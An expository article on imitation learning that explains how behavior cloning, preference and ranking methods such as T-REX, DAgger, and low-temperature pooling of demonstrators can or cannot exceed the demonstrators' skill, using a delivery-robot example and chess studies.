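# Learning policies that outperform their demonstrators from rankings and comparisons

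## What do demonstrations, rankings and comparisons each tell a learner?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program or robot learns a task from examples given by a demonstrator, which can be a person or another program. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, but a learner that copies a mediocre demonstrator usually ends up mediocre too. If the learner is also told which of several attempts went better, it can estimate what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and look for a better way to achieve it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that did this successfully on simulated robots and Atari video games.

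Take a delivery robot in an office building. At any moment the robot is in some state, which covers where it stands, what it carries and who is in the corridor. It picks an action, such as turning left or braking, and ends up in a new state. The sequence of states and actions from one attempt at the task is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. What the robot's owner cares about is the true reward, a function that scores states: 0.5 for each delivery and -0.5 for each collision. The robot never sees this function. The sum of the true reward along a trajectory is the trajectory's return. (Many papers multiply a reward that arrives t steps into the attempt by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The robot example leaves discounting out.)

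An operator steers the robot by remote control three times, not very well. Two other routes are possible, but nobody shows them to the robot.

| Route | Deliveries | Collisions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2 | 6 | -2 |
| Second demonstration | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third demonstration | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Route A (never shown) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Route B (never shown) | 8 | 12 | -2 |

The three demonstrations have an average return of -0.17. Route B makes more deliveries than any of them, but its 12 collisions reduce its return to that of the worst demonstration.

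### Three ways to arrive at a policy

Behavior cloning is the most direct use of demonstrations. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as an input and the demonstrator's action there as the label. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses a version that chooses the policy maximizing the product of π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, over all the demonstrated pairs. This calculation does not include deliveries or collisions. If the operator turned left at some junction on seven passes out of ten, the clone will turn left there about 70% of the time.

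Reinforcement learning requires a reward function but no demonstrator. The learner tries actions, collects reward and shifts its policy toward the actions that raised the return. With the true reward, the delivery robot could find route A by trial and error. The same procedure also runs on an estimated reward function, but the robot will then pursue whatever the estimate scores highly, even where the estimate is wrong.

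Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts to collect some unknown reward, and it searches for a reward function that explains the observed behavior. Reinforcement learning then turns this learned reward into a policy. This is less direct than cloning, but a learned reward can still score what happens in a corridor that the demonstrator never entered, where a clone has little information about how to act.

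### Choosing among two, choosing among everything

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and comparisons as choices, although they look like very different kinds of evidence. A person comparing two trajectories chooses between them, while a person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses among all the trajectories they could have produced. In both cases, the model makes an option exponentially more likely the higher its return.

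For comparisons this is the Bradley-Terry model. Write J(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ. The probability that a judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂ is

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(β·J(τ₁)) / [exp(β·J(τ₁)) + exp(β·J(τ₂))]

where β is a number, zero or larger, for how reliable the judge is. At β = 0 the judge tosses a coin, and as β grows the judge picks the better trajectory almost every time. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(-β·lead)), where the lead is J(τ₁) - J(τ₂), so nothing matters except the difference in return. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*: the gap in points predicts who wins.

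The third demonstration leads the second by 1.5. With β = 1, the odds that a judge prefers the third are e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. That is a probability of 0.82, so the judge prefers the second nearly one time in five. The third demonstration leads the first by 3.5, which raises the probability to 0.97. If a judge makes all three possible comparisons independently, the chance that all three agree with the true returns is only about 0.70. A learner uses the formula in reverse, starting with the judgments and looking for the reward function that makes them most probable.

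For a demonstration, the numerator stays the same, but the denominator becomes a sum over every trajectory the demonstrator could have chosen, which is a much stronger claim about the person. If the five routes in the table were the only ones available, a demonstrator with β = 1 would take route A 96% of the time and would produce the first demonstration less than once in a thousand attempts. The operator's actual driving is therefore very unlikely under the true reward, and a learner that fits this model with β fixed at 1 will favor some other reward that makes the driving more likely. Lowering β would also account for the bad driving, but a demonstrator with β near zero acts almost at random, so the demonstrations would carry almost no information about the reward.

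The operator may be unable to drive route A, in which case the sum should not have included it. Jeon and colleagues describe this as the general risk of implicit choices, because nobody observes the set of options and the learner may assume the wrong set. A comparison avoids this problem because a judge can report that the third attempt went better than the second without being able to drive.

A comparison also gives the learner less information than a demonstration, though. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, with an unknown weight w₁ per delivery and w₂ per collision. If a perfectly reliable judge prefers the third demonstration to the second, the learner can conclude that 2w₁ - w₂ ≥ 0. The line 2w₁ = w₂ divides the space of possible weights in two, and the learner discards everything on one side of it. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal with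 a rug in the way. Comparing a path across the rug with a path around it eliminated the rewards that favor walking on the rug, but left open whether reaching the goal was good, because both paths reached it. A demonstration in the same world settled both points, because the demonstrator had also passed over paths that missed the goal.

Whether demonstrations or comparisons tell a learner more depends on how many of each it has. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a region of reward weights remains possible after each signal. With a budget of five queries in an example environment, demonstrations left the smallest region, because each demonstration imposes many constraints and each comparison only one. With unlimited queries, comparisons left a smaller region than demonstrations, because they can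 rank all trajectories, including the bad ones, which no number of optimal demonstrations can do.

The analysis by Larian and colleagues assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. If the demonstrator is mediocre, any of the many constraints in each demonstration may be wrong. For example, reading the third demonstration as the best possible route implies that 6 deliveries with 3 collisions are better than 10 deliveries with none, which is false. Demonstrations therefore shouldn't be expected to keep their advantage on a small budget when the demonstrator leaves room for improvement, which is the case of interest.

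The third demonstration had two more deliveries and one fewer collision than the second, and even an accurate comparison does not show which of these differences led the judge to prefer it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the temporal credit assignment problem, in which the judgment covers the whole trajectory and the algorithm has to work out which states or actions account for it. A single comparison does not show how large the lead is either, but repeated noisy comparisons do. If 82 judges out of 100 prefer the third demonstration and β is 1, the lead must be about 1.5.

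A ranking is a set of mutually consistent comparisons. Ranking m trajectories from worst to best yields m(m-1)/2 comparisons, so three demonstrations give 3 and a dozen give 66. Numerical ratings work too, because a learner can always convert scores to an order, although Wirth and colleagues point out that an order cannot in general be converted back to scores.

### Better than the average demonstration, or better than the best

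Brown and colleagues distinguish two senses of "better than the demonstrator" in the paper that introduced D-REX, a successor to T-REX. In the weaker sense, the policy's expected return is higher than the average return of the demonstrations. In the stronger sense, it is higher than the return of the best single demonstration. In both cases, return is measured with the true reward, which is available to the experimenter but not to the learner.

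For the delivery robot, the two bars are -0.17 and 1.5. A policy that reproduced the second demonstration on every run would have a return of 0 and clear the first bar without doing anything new. The bars can also be far apart in real experiments. On the Atari game Beam Rider, the demonstrations that Brown and colleagues used averaged 1,524 points, and the best scored 2,216. GAIL, an imitation method they ran for comparison, averaged 1,778, so it cleared the first bar but not the second.

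The stronger sense is more interesting when rankings are available. A learner that knows the order of the demonstrations can discard the bad ones and clone the best, and if the cloning goes well it will reach about 1.5 without inferring what the operator wanted. To get well past 1.5 with a learned reward, the reward must extrapolate, which means correctly scoring behavior better than any it was trained on, such as route A. The stronger test compares an average with a single run that may have been lucky, so it becomes harder to pass as the demonstrator becomes more erratic.

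### Judging what one cannot perform

Learning from judgments grew out of tasks that nobody could demonstrate. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarm robotics, where many small robots have to produce some collective behavior. A person can hardly act as one robot in a swarm, and usually doesn't know what each robot should do, but can watch two swarms and tell which is doing better.

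In Akrour and colleagues' method, the robot carries out a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the algorithm fits an estimate of the return to all the rankings so far, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well on the estimate but differs from those it has already tried. The cycle then repeats. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, while a baseline that used the expert's preferences directly, with no learned estimate, needed 140. The "expert" in these runs was a rule that favored whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, so the result is evidence that the algorithm needs fewer judgments, but it doesn't show that people can supply good ones.

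The same conference included *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), which also aimed to combine preference learning with reinforcement learning. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the algorithm choose more carefully which policy to show next. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, a classic car-control task and a simulated cancer treatment.

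Cancer treatment shows why one might want to learn from preferences. A numerical reward has to include a value for a patient's death. Wirth and colleagues observe that an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms and that any finite one is arbitrary, whereas comparing two courses of treatment requires no such number. By the time of their survey, researchers had asked experts to compare single actions, single states and whole trajectories. Whole trajectories had become the most common choice. Wirth and colleagues consider them arguably the least demanding for the expert, who can look at how each attempt turned out, whereas comparing two actions requires knowing where each would eventually lead.

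In the 2011 loop, the robot produced the attempts and the expert judged them until the behavior was good enough, so there was no demonstrator to surpass. T-REX instead starts from a fixed set of ranked attempts and uses no further judgments while the policy trains, so its success depends on how the learned reward scores behavior that nobody has ranked. According to Brown and colleagues, earlier work on learning from ranked demonstrations had used only rewards linear in hand-crafted features and had not studied whether such rewards extrapolate.

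## Why does behavior cloning end up near its demonstrator's skill?

If nobody ranks the three demonstrations, the delivery robot can still copy the operator. Behavior cloning maximizes the product of the probabilities π(a|s), which is equivalent to minimizing

L(π) = -Σ log π(a|s)

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of a state s and an action a. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical systems, gives the same objective for policies that output probabilities.

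### The best possible clone is a copy

The operator turned left at the junction on seven passes out of ten. Suppose the three right turns led into a crowded corridor where collisions are likely. If the clone turns left with probability p, the probability of the ten recorded turns is p⁷(1-p)³. This is 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9, which would be better driving. At p = 1 it is zero, because a policy that never turns right could not have produced the three recorded right turns. Behavior cloning chooses the p that maximizes this probability, which is 0.7, so the clone learns to make the bad turn 30% of the time.

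The same happens in every state. Write n(s) for the number of times the demonstrator visited state s, and p̂ₛ for the shares of those visits on which the demonstrator took each action. Grouping the terms of L(π) by state gives

L(π) = Σ n(s) · [H(p̂ₛ) + KL(p̂ₛ ‖ πₛ)]

where πₛ is the policy's own distribution over actions in s. The first term, H, is the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which measures how unpredictable they were. The learner can't change it. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at πₛ = p̂ₛ, and with unlimited data p̂ₛ becomes the demonstrator's true action distribution, mistakes included. (This assumes that the learner's class of policies is flexible enough to include the demonstrator's.)

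*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator and the clone, measured over whole trajectories, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The result covers demonstrators who sometimes act at random. The paper assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator because it goes on to use the clone as a starting point for finding an optimal policy, but the convergence theorem's conditions concern only the class of policies. A poor demonstrator's clone therefore converges just as quickly to the poor policy. The paper notes that its bound measures closeness to the demonstrator, not distance from the optimum.

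Two identical policies in the same building produce the same distribution of trajectories, so they have the same expected return. The operator's three demonstrations average 4 deliveries and 4.33 collisions. If they are typical of the operator's driving, a perfect clone will average a return of about -0.17 per run. Another hundred hours of similar driving would let the learner estimate the operator's habits more precisely, but the clone's average return would still be about -0.17.

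### Two operators with opposite aims

A better method of fitting the same recordings would not help without a further assumption. Suppose a saboteur's true reward is the operator's with the signs reversed, 0.5 for each collision and -0.5 for each delivery, but the saboteur is clumsy and happens to drive exactly the three demonstrated routes. The recordings would then be identical, so L(π) would be the same in both cases for every policy π, and so would the resulting clones.

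This clone earns -0.17 by the operator's reward and 0.17 by the saboteur's. The two returns add up to zero for any policy, so a change that raises the operator's return by one point lowers the saboteur's by one point. A learner with only the recordings has no reason to prefer that change to its opposite. One reliable judgment that the third demonstration went better than the first would rule out the saboteur's reward. An assumption that the demonstrator drives better than chance might also rule it out, but the cloning objective doesn't include one.

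Behavior cloning is "capped" at its demonstrator's skill only in the sense that nothing in training rewards the clone for doing better. A clone could still do better, because limited data or a small network will make it differ from the demonstrator somewhere, and some of those differences may help. Brown and colleagues expect a clone to match the demonstrator's average performance at best, or to do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are close to random.

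A more accurate copy leaves less room for such luck. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, turns a Kullback-Leibler divergence into a limit on how much two expected values can differ. If the divergence between the clone's and the demonstrator's distributions of trajectories is 0.02, their expected returns can differ in either direction by at most 10% of the range of possible returns.

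### Small errors in long tasks

An imperfect clone can also perform well below its demonstrator. In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next question. But a robot's wrong turn can put it in a corridor where the operator never drove.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let the task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The argument is easiest to follow for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state:

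1. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done. It is therefore still in states that the demonstrator visits, where its average error rate is ε.
2. There are T steps at which the first mistake could happen, so the probability of making any mistake during the run is at most Tε.
3. After the first mistake there is no guarantee. The clone may be somewhere it has no examples for and get every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T.

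Multiplying the two gives

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone has at most a 10% chance of leaving the demonstrator's path and can lose at most 100 if it does. The expected loss is therefore at most 10 of a possible 100. A classifier with the same error rate on 100 unrelated questions would lose 0.1 on average. If the task is twice as long, the bound rises to 40 of a possible 200.

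Some tasks reach this bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example from the earlier paper in which the extra cost is T²ε when the demonstrator's own cost is zero. The formula fits a clone that makes all its errors on the first step, going wrong in one run out of ten and never recovering. If the errors are spread evenly over the 100 steps, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 5, because a later mistake affects fewer steps.

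Ross and colleagues also observed the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, they trained a simple controller on a person's driving to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a near-optimal planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The clone often got stuck pressed against an obstacle, a situation that never arose in the demonstrations.

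For the same reason, low error on the demonstrations doesn't reliably predict how well a robot will perform. *Physical AI* makes this point about current systems and recommends checking which states the demonstrations cover before blaming supervised learning itself. The survey also notes that policies trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

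### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains a clone, runs it, records the states it reaches, and asks the demonstrator for the right action in each. It then adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. After a few rounds, the data include the states that the clone's own mistakes lead to.

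In the kart game, after 15 rounds of one lap each, the policy no longer fell off the track. In the Mario game, DAgger's policies covered about 3,000 units, much farther than plain cloning, in stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

The guaranteed bound on the loss improves from T²ε to uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.2, apart from the constant. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. Since u depends on how well the demonstrator recovers, a mediocre demonstrator may weaken this guarantee as well.

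DAgger fixes the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the clone encounters, but the labels are still the demonstrator's own choices. An operator who tends to turn into the crowded corridor will recommend that turn when asked, and a robot that follows the advice perfectly will still score about -0.17. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that methods of this kind don't use information about how much worse one action is than another. They developed a variant that does, but plain demonstrations don't supply the information it needs.

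DAgger also requires a demonstrator available throughout training, so it cannot work from old recordings alone. It is still a standard method for reducing compounding errors in robotics, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

### How much does the length of the task matter?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given and does not specify how many demonstrations a learner needs to make it small. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reexamined this question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and found that long tasks hinder behavior cloning less than researchers had thought.

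Suppose the learner has n demonstrations of T steps each and chooses among |Π| candidate policies, and that returns lie between 0 and R. Leaving out constants, the older analysis bounds the clone's loss by R·T·log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues remove the factor T, proving a bound of R·log|Π|/n for cloning with the log-probability objective given above when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T, so this bound grows in proportion to T instead of T².

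The improvement comes from counting runs instead of steps. Let q be the probability that the clone disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during a run. This probability is the same on the demonstrator's runs as on the clone's own, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The error measured on the demonstrations therefore doesn't grow when the clone acts on its own, and the clone loses at most R·q.

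In the earlier example, an error rate of 0.001 per step allowed q to be as high as 0.1, so the bound on the loss is again 100 × 0.1 = 10. If q itself is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1. Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still correct, but making the loss small takes fewer demonstrations than the older analysis implied.

This result depends on two conditions. The clone must use the same parameters at every step, as a single neural network does, because with a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence returns. The candidate policies must also include the demonstrator's own. Foster and colleagues show that under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning's dependence on T for every class of policies.

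A mediocre human demonstrator is unlikely to be perfectly consistent. With an erratic demonstrator, the loss in return shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, so four times as many demonstrations halve it instead of quartering it. Cloning can therefore be slow to reach even a mediocre demonstrator's average return. The loss also depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the return. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and interaction does not avoid this in the worst case. The 1/√n rate agrees with *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, because a divergence that shrinks as 1/N implies a gap in return that shrinks as 1/√N, by Pinsker's inequality.

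Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps. For a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, with rewards rescaled so that the possible return did not grow with length, the clone's loss hardly depended on the length of the run. In Beam Rider it fell slightly on longer runs. The loss rose a little with length in a car-navigation task, and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex policy.

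These conditions were favorable, however, because each clone had the same network architecture as its demonstrator, which guaranteed that the candidate policies included the right one. There is no such guarantee when the demonstrator is a human operator. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks in which the learner observes only part of the state, and reported that results depended strongly on length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. Comparing its results with those of Foster and colleagues, the paper suggests that the more fundamental cause may be a class of policies that cannot represent the demonstrator, rather than a shortage of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this, because under one common measure of how badly the class fits, the error that remains even with unlimited data is multiplied by R·T.

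The bound is also of no use when actions are continuous. A robot that chooses a steering angle instead of "left" or "right" will almost never match the operator exactly, so q is close to 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the related objection that, in continuous control, a learner can't feasibly estimate the demonstrator's policy in the kind of distance the analysis requires.

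*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator and the physical system are smooth and stable and the clone is a simple policy. With discrete actions the growth is at most polynomial. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns from fixed recordings can rule out exponential growth. The exponential growth occurs in worst cases constructed to be difficult, and Foster and colleagues did not see it in their experiments with a simulated walker, which also had continuous actions.

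One common remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that its success can't be explained only by the policy making fewer decisions and so having fewer chances to go wrong. For a worst case in which errors compound as 2 to the power of the number of steps, the paper proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces the compounding. A policy that acts on a delayed state gets exactly the same reduction as a chunked one, even though it still makes a decision at every step.

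All of these bounds limit how far a clone can fall below its demonstrator. Better bounds or better cloning methods would bring the delivery robot closer to -0.17 from below, but nothing in them would push it higher.

### Cloned policies in the D-REX study

Brown and colleagues' D-REX method begins by cloning the demonstrator, so their paper reports how well plain clones performed. The demonstrators were partially trained reinforcement learning programs. The clones learned from one 1,000-step recording for each simulated robot (Hopper and HalfCheetah) and ten demonstrations for each Atari game.

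| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone's average | Clone's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 208.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | -115.9 | 179.8 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 1,268.6 | 776.6 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 29.75 | 10.1 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 83.4 | 27.0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 1,013.75 | 721.1 |
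| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 530.0 | 109.8 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 426.5 | 187.1 |

Six of the nine clones scored below the average demonstration and three scored above it. The Hopper and Breakout clones were typical of the six, scoring 8% and 14% below the average demonstration. The Enduro and Seaquest clones scored within 3% of their demonstrators.

Pong and Q*bert are exceptions where the clone outscored the average demonstration, and the Q*bert clone even beat the best one, but the evidence for a real improvement is weak. Each score is the best average from three random seeds, with 20 trials per seed, and choosing the best of three inflates the score. If the standard deviations describe 20 trials, the Q*bert clone's average has a standard error of about 160 points, so its lead of 244 over the average demonstration is only about 1.5 standard errors. The Pong clone's lead is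 about 2.3 standard errors, but the demonstrator's average in Pong is also uncertain because it comes from only ten demonstrations.

The worst result was on HalfCheetah, where the clone's score fell from 187.7 to below zero. The task has continuous actions, and the clone had only one recording to learn from. Compounding errors or the shortage of data could explain the drop, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish their effects.

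## When does plain imitation beat its teachers anyway?

A perfect clone of the delivery robot's operator makes the bad right turn at the junction 30% of the time, because it picks each action at random with the probabilities it has learned. If the robot always took the most probable action instead, it would turn left every time and avoid the crowded corridor, without any rankings or change in training. The previous section's argument doesn't rule this out, because it applied to a clone that reproduces the demonstrator's choices in their original proportions.

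When plain imitation outperforms its demonstrators, the improvement is a side effect. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that people are often confused about how a mimic could outperform its expert, and states that imitation learning does not generally aim for this.

### Averaging out random mistakes

Always taking the demonstrator's most frequent action helps when that action is also the best one. If a demonstrator takes the best action 60% of the time and makes various mistakes the other 40%, an imitator that follows this rule takes the best action every time. The best action doesn't need a majority; it only has to be more frequent than each of the others. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, plays the best one 10% of the time and otherwise picks any of the 30 at random. The best move then has a probability of 13%, and every other move has 3%.

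A clone that trains on the pooled recordings of many demonstrators and then takes the most probable action in effect takes a majority vote in every state. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five judges the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 101 judges about 98%.

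Programs that generate text or moves usually control this with a number called the temperature, τ. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the operator's 70% and 30% stay as they are. At τ = 0.5 they become 84% and 16%, and at τ = 0.1 the left turn has a probability above 99.9%.

A low temperature can hurt performance in a task with many steps. Suppose the operator, standing in front of a lift, presses the button with probability 0.1 each second and otherwise waits. The operator gets into the lift after about ten seconds on average. A robot that always takes the most frequent action, waiting, never presses the button.

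### Chess networks that outplayed their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the voting idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter networks to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, an online chess site. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks were never given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. For comparison, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the mean Lichess rating as 1525, with only 5% of players below 1000.

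Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the one limited to 1000 nearer 1450. Under the Elo formula, even a player rated 1450 can expect to score about 93% against one rated 1000. These two networks exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, and the network limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

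Zhang and colleagues also checked where the improvement came from by using Stockfish to estimate the probability of winning after each move in 100 games by the weakest network. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this probability by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

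The theory behind the experiment assumes unlimited data, a learner that can represent any policy, and demonstrators who are all equally likely to have supplied the action in any given state. "Transcendence" means a higher expected reward than that of the best demonstrator. (This compares one average with another, so a single lucky run doesn't raise the bar.) Zhang and colleagues prove the following:

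- At τ = 1, transcendence is impossible. The clone's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.
- Transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the policy that always takes the most probable action beats the best demonstrator.
- That condition holds for a single demonstrator who acts optimally except for a fixed share of uniformly random actions.
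- It also holds for a group in which each member is optimal in one part of the state space and uniformly random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of these parts.

In the group case, exactly one member knows the best action in each state, and the others spread their choices evenly over all the actions. With ten players and 30 legal moves, the best move again gets 13% of the choices and each other move gets 3%. All four results depend on scoring each action on its own, so they don't cover problems like the one with the lift.

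Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They measured the entropy of players' moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times and found that it fell as the rating limit rose. They argue that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results give some support to the first half of this account. They trained networks called Maia to predict human moves, each on players from one narrow rating band. A network's top prediction is roughly the most common choice among players in its band. The top predictions of the networks for ratings of about 1100 and 1900 were the same in 65% of positions, whereas those of the 1100 network matched individual players' moves at most 51% of the time. Obvious moves account for some of the agreement between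 the networks, but one would expect such agreement if weak players differ from strong ones partly through random mistakes.

The second half is less certain. The entropy comparison uses only three datasets and covers mostly openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely recur. A small network that plays without seeing the board might also have a ceiling near 1500, whoever its teachers are. A later result may reflect a similar ceiling. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network about four times as large on games by players rated 1800 or higher. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised its strength only from 1837 to 1890, on an engine scale that does not correspond to Lichess ratings.

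In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had five simulated demonstrators label the same kind of data, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. Each demonstrator made consistent errors, but in different places from the others. A clone of all five beat the best of them when the differences were large and the temperature was low. Pooling can therefore remove one demonstrator's consistent errors as well as random ones, provided that the other demonstrators don't share those consistent errors.

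### Combining demonstrators with different strengths

If some demonstrators supply more of the recordings in the situations they handle well, a clone can beat all of them even at τ = 1. Suppose one operator takes the right turn 90% of the time in a building's east wing and 10% in its west wing, and a second operator does the reverse. Both are right half the time overall. If each supplies half of the recordings in each wing, the clone is also right half the time, and a vote ends in a tie. If each supplies 80% of the recordings in their better wing, the clone is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A low temperature then raises this to 100%.

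Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route skill selection, as opposed to the skill denoising of the chess study. For two demonstrators a and b, they prove that a clone at τ = 1 can beat both only if

E[(rₐ(x) - r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) - g(b|x))] > 0

where x is a situation from the test, rₐ(x) is a's expected reward there, and g(a|x) is the share of the data on x that comes from a. In words, the better demonstrator in a situation must tend to be the one who supplies more of its data. In the delivery example the product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in both wings with the 80% split, and zero with equal shares. The condition is necessary but not sufficient.

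Abreu and colleagues tested these routes with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world of about 54,500 facts. To test denoising, they gave each expert a random 20% of the facts and a random false belief about each of the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1. To test selection, they gave each expert 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain subjects. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect with enough experts, and it improved when the experts kept more strictly to subjects they knew.

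A third route, skill generalization, covers questions that no single expert can answer. For example, to say which award a film's screenwriter received, the model may have to combine one expert's knowledge of who the screenwriter is with another's knowledge of the award. The model answered such questions correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate answer first, which splits the question into two that some expert can answer.

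These experiments confirm that the routes work when their conditions hold. But the researchers built those conditions into the simulated experts, so the results don't show how often real demonstrators make independent mistakes or keep to what they know.

### Mistakes that most demonstrators share

Suppose the left turn at the junction had been the bad one. The operator would then make the wrong turn 70% of the time, and a robot that always takes the most frequent action would make it every time. As with the saboteur, the learner can't tell from the recordings alone whether lowering the temperature will help or hurt.

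Voting has the same problem when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that in such cases the chance of choosing the right answer goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

Judges who are right more often than not on average can share some mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time at three quarters of the junctions in a building and always wrong at the rest. Each is then right 60% of the time overall, like the judges in the earlier example, but adding more judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 75%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, for yes-or-no votes with unlimited voters, the majority's error rate equals the probability of a situation in which voters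 are right less than half the time.

Chess players share mistakes to some extent. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict, from the board alone, whether more than 10% of players would blunder in a common position. It was right 76.9% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. Blunders cluster in certain positions, but a vote can still produce a good move when 10% or 20% of players blunder. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that a Maia network also reproduced most of the human biases it examined, such as a preference for captures and checks, and a vote can't remove a bias that most players have.

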